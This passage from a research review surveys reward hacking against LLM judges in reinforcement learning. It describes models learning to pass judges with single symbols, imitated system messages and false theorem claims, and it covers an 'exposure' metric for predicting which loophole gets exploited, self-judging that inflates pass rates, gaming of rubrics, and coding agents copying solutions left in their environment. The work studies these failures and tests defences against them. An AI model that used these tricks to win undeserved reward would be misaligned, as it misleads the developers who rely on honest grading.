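Retraining worked well, though most of the improvement came from the 160,000 ordinary verdicts, which reduced the average from 12.6% to 1.1%. For the last row, Zhao and colleagues took the opening sentences of 20,000 model-written solutions, labelled them as wrong and added them to this training data. Asking for written reasoning and taking a majority of five votes was unreliable, lowering Qwen2.5-72B's average to 50.9% but raising Qwen2.5-7B's to 40.4%.

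Some newer judges still have this weakness. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) report that Qwen3.6-35B accepted one meaningless symbol as the answer to 84.7% of mathematics problems, though it rejected almost all the other worthless answers they tried. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each worthless answer on at most 1.5% of problems.

### Predicting which loophole a model will find

Training can reward a trick only after the model produces it, so a list of a judge's weaknesses does not show which one a model will exploit. Before training, Lyu and colleagues therefore gave each judge a fixed example of each of 14 kinds of worthless answer on 471 problems and recorded how often each kind passed. They also sampled 4,000 answers from the model to see how often it produced each kind. They call the product of the two rates exposure. Multiplying exposure by the 256 answers in each training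 step gives the expected number of false passes per step.

The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, produced answers of any of the 14 kinds on its own in only 19 of 174,760 responses. The team therefore first fine-tuned it on its own correct answers, replacing some with worthless ones at different rates. In the main experiment, they replaced about a quarter of the examples.

The model began to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven judges. The kind of answer it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest false-pass rate in only six and the highest production rate in only two. A judge's ordinary accuracy did not predict whether the model would exploit it. The model exploited a judge with 97.9% balanced accuracy in all three runs on hard problems, but a judge with 93.3% in only one of three.

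In six further runs, the team mixed in only two kinds of worthless answer, which made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that exposure and one of its two factors gave opposite predictions. The table shows one of the two runs for each pair.

| Kind of answer | Share of the model's answers | Judge's false-pass rate | Expected false passes per step | Exploited first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
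| Claim to have analysed the problem | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | Yes |
| Claim that a theorem proves the answer | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | No |
| Single symbol | 2.5% | 69% | 4.3 | Yes |
| Opening phrase with no solution | 0.7% | 86% | 1.5 | No |
| Claim that a theorem proves the answer | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | Yes |
| Imitation of a system message | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | No |

Exposure correctly predicted the first loophole in all six runs but was less informative about what happened next. In three of the four runs with the first two pairs, the other kind of answer, which the judge accepted more often, had become dominant by the end of training.

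In a separate test of whether blocking a loophole helps, Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a fixed rule that rejected one kind of answer. In three runs, they correctly predicted which loophole the model would exploit first. In the fourth, they expected it to imitate a system message, but it exploited the loophole ranked third. The judge accepted imitated system messages 30% of the time, but it already accepted 26% of the model's answers overall, so the trick offered almost no advantage. A refined score that allows for the judge's overall acceptance rate also failed to predict the exploited loophole, ranking it second.

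Blocking the original loophole delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps, after which the model found another. Fixing one known weakness is therefore a poor defence if the judge has several.

All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, which is consistent with the arithmetic above. The training method compares eight answers to the same problem and rewards those that score above the group's average. A false pass on a hard problem may be the only pass in its group, so it receives a strong reward. The reward is weaker on an easy problem because most of the other answers also pass.

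The study used one small model, and the researchers already knew all 14 kinds of worthless answer. In three control runs without added examples, the model exploited no loopholes within 300 steps. The results therefore support adding examples as a way to rank known loopholes, but they do not show how often a larger model would discover new ones.

### Judging without a reference answer

The judges in both of these studies had the correct answer, but the judge in Zhou (2026), *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, did not. Qwen3-4B answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers, and was then trained to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou used the official answers only to measure accuracy.

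Two rounds of training raised the share of the model's answers that the judge passed from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. The judge accepted 65% of wrong answers before training and 91% afterwards. The wrong answers after training were clearly laid out solutions with arithmetic errors, rather than meaningless symbols. Other judges also accepted them more often than the original wrong answers, with Llama 3.1 8B going from 48% to 57% and Gemma 3 12B from 76% to 92%.

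Zhou also trained the model against a panel of three judges from different model families, all of which had to accept an answer. The share of wrong answers that passed all three still rose from 41% to 73%. A larger judge not used in training accepted 56% of wrong answers before the training and 85% after it. The model evidently learned to exploit errors that the judges shared, so a panel's accuracy on ordinary work would overstate how well it protects against a model trained to pass it.

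The prompts suppressed the model's reasoning, which kept its accuracy low and left a lot of room for false passes. The judge's pass rate can exceed the true accuracy by no more than the share of wrong answers, so a model that is right 20% of the time can be overrated by up to 80 percentage points. In this experiment, the gap reached 74 points. When the model could reason at length, its starting accuracy was 84% and the gap was only 9 points. Gemma 3 12B, trained in the same way, learned to exploit its own judging in three of five runs.

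When told to recompute the work, the judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers, but it accepted only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing. In a separate test, the judge solved each problem without seeing the model's answer and accepted only an exact match. Using this method as the training reward produced no false passes on about 380 wrong answers. In effect, the judge was creating its own reference answer, as GPT-4 did in the 2023 test by Zheng and colleagues.

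Having the judge commit to a solution before grading works only if the judge can solve the task. On programming problems, Zhou used the judge's verdicts to pick one of 16 programs. With the smallest judge, which has 1.7 billion parameters, the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true pass rate was 59 percentage points, and committing to a solution first widened it to 64. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, committing first narrowed the gap from 38 points to 23.

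Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found the same leniency without training a model against the judge. They had LLM judges mark answers in three languages with and without a reference answer. Adding the reference reversed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings, though the typical rate was lower. Human labels for a subset of the answers generally supported the changes.

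*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) also reports a large benefit from giving the judge a reference answer. Balanced accuracy was 0.919 with a reference and 0.645 with neither a reference nor other background knowledge. On summaries, which can be correct in many forms, a reference instead made the judge flag more correct sentences as errors, although the increase was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods.

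### Training on rubrics

A rubric can provide a reward when a question has no single correct answer. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and scientific questions, using either a weak or a strong judge. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly passed and counted how many a panel of three frontier models unanimously rejected.

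| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | New passes rejected by the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Some of the rise could occur without exploitation, because random errors make up more of the new passes as real improvement slows. But GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising after the panel's had levelled off, which random errors would not explain. In about a third of the false passes, the criterion had several requirements and the answer met only some of them.

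Even with the strong judge, the model exploited gaps in the rubric. In medicine, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer and less accurate. Criteria that rewarded including something carried about 90% of the rubric's weight, so adding material raised the score more than avoiding errors did.

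*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a similar result with Qwen3-4B. Training raised its score on detailed medical rubrics from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In response to a message about a baby with a fever, the model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. Giving credit for a group of criteria only when the answer met all of them, and adding conditions that cancelled a group's credit, raised the second score to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1.

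Gains from training against a judge can mostly hold up under other judges. *How2Everything* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-8B to write step-by-step instructions raised its score by 10.1 points under the training judge, 8.8 under GPT-5 and 8.0 under Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, the other judges may share some of the training judge's errors.

### How far this applies to long technical work

In most of these rubric studies, a stronger model grades the work instead of an expert. Physicians wrote the criteria in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro applied them. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), experts compared research plans, but only in machine learning and only for the final model. *CogEvol* (2026) compares a training reward with human ratings of 128 generated web pages. The two ranked the pages similarly, but the reward averaged 0.54 and the human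 rating 0.25 on the same scale. No published experiment seems to have had experts grade long technical work at several stages of training, so nobody knows how quickly a judge's verdicts would diverge from the experts'.

Exploitation also occurs when models are trained as agents, not only when they give short answers. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes coding agents that copied solutions left in their working environment. In one early run, agents did this in 12% of all attempts at one set of tasks and in 43% of the attempts that were rewarded. They were exploiting the environment more than a judge, but on other tasks, a model grader's leniency towards invalid tool use contributed to repeated collapses in reward. Training was stable after the developers strengthened the checks, shortened the attempts and gave malformed tool calls a reward of zero.

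The basic mechanism should carry over to research replications or financial models, since training will reinforce any shortcut that an agent produces and the judge rewards, but the specific rates will not. Long tasks are expensive to run, so an agent may produce far fewer attempts per step. If 1% of attempts contain a trick that passes 90% of the time, 256 attempts per step yield about two false passes, while 16 yield one every seven steps. But a rubric with hundreds of criteria offers many places to gain undeserved credit, and one false statement in a README could affect several verdicts. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that a model trained on rubrics increasingly claimed to have satisfied them even when the required derivation was missing.

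Having the judge commit to an answer first is also harder, because a judge cannot easily write its own replication of a paper and look for an exact match. It could recompute individual figures or rerun code, which would give some evidence independent of the agent's account.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant known biases in a judge and record when a model starts to exploit them, so they don't need expert grades. This method cannot reveal the judge's own unknown weaknesses. To find those, experts would have to grade samples of the model's work throughout training. At PaperBench's assumed cost of $1,200 per submission, grading 20 submissions at each of three stages would cost $72,000.
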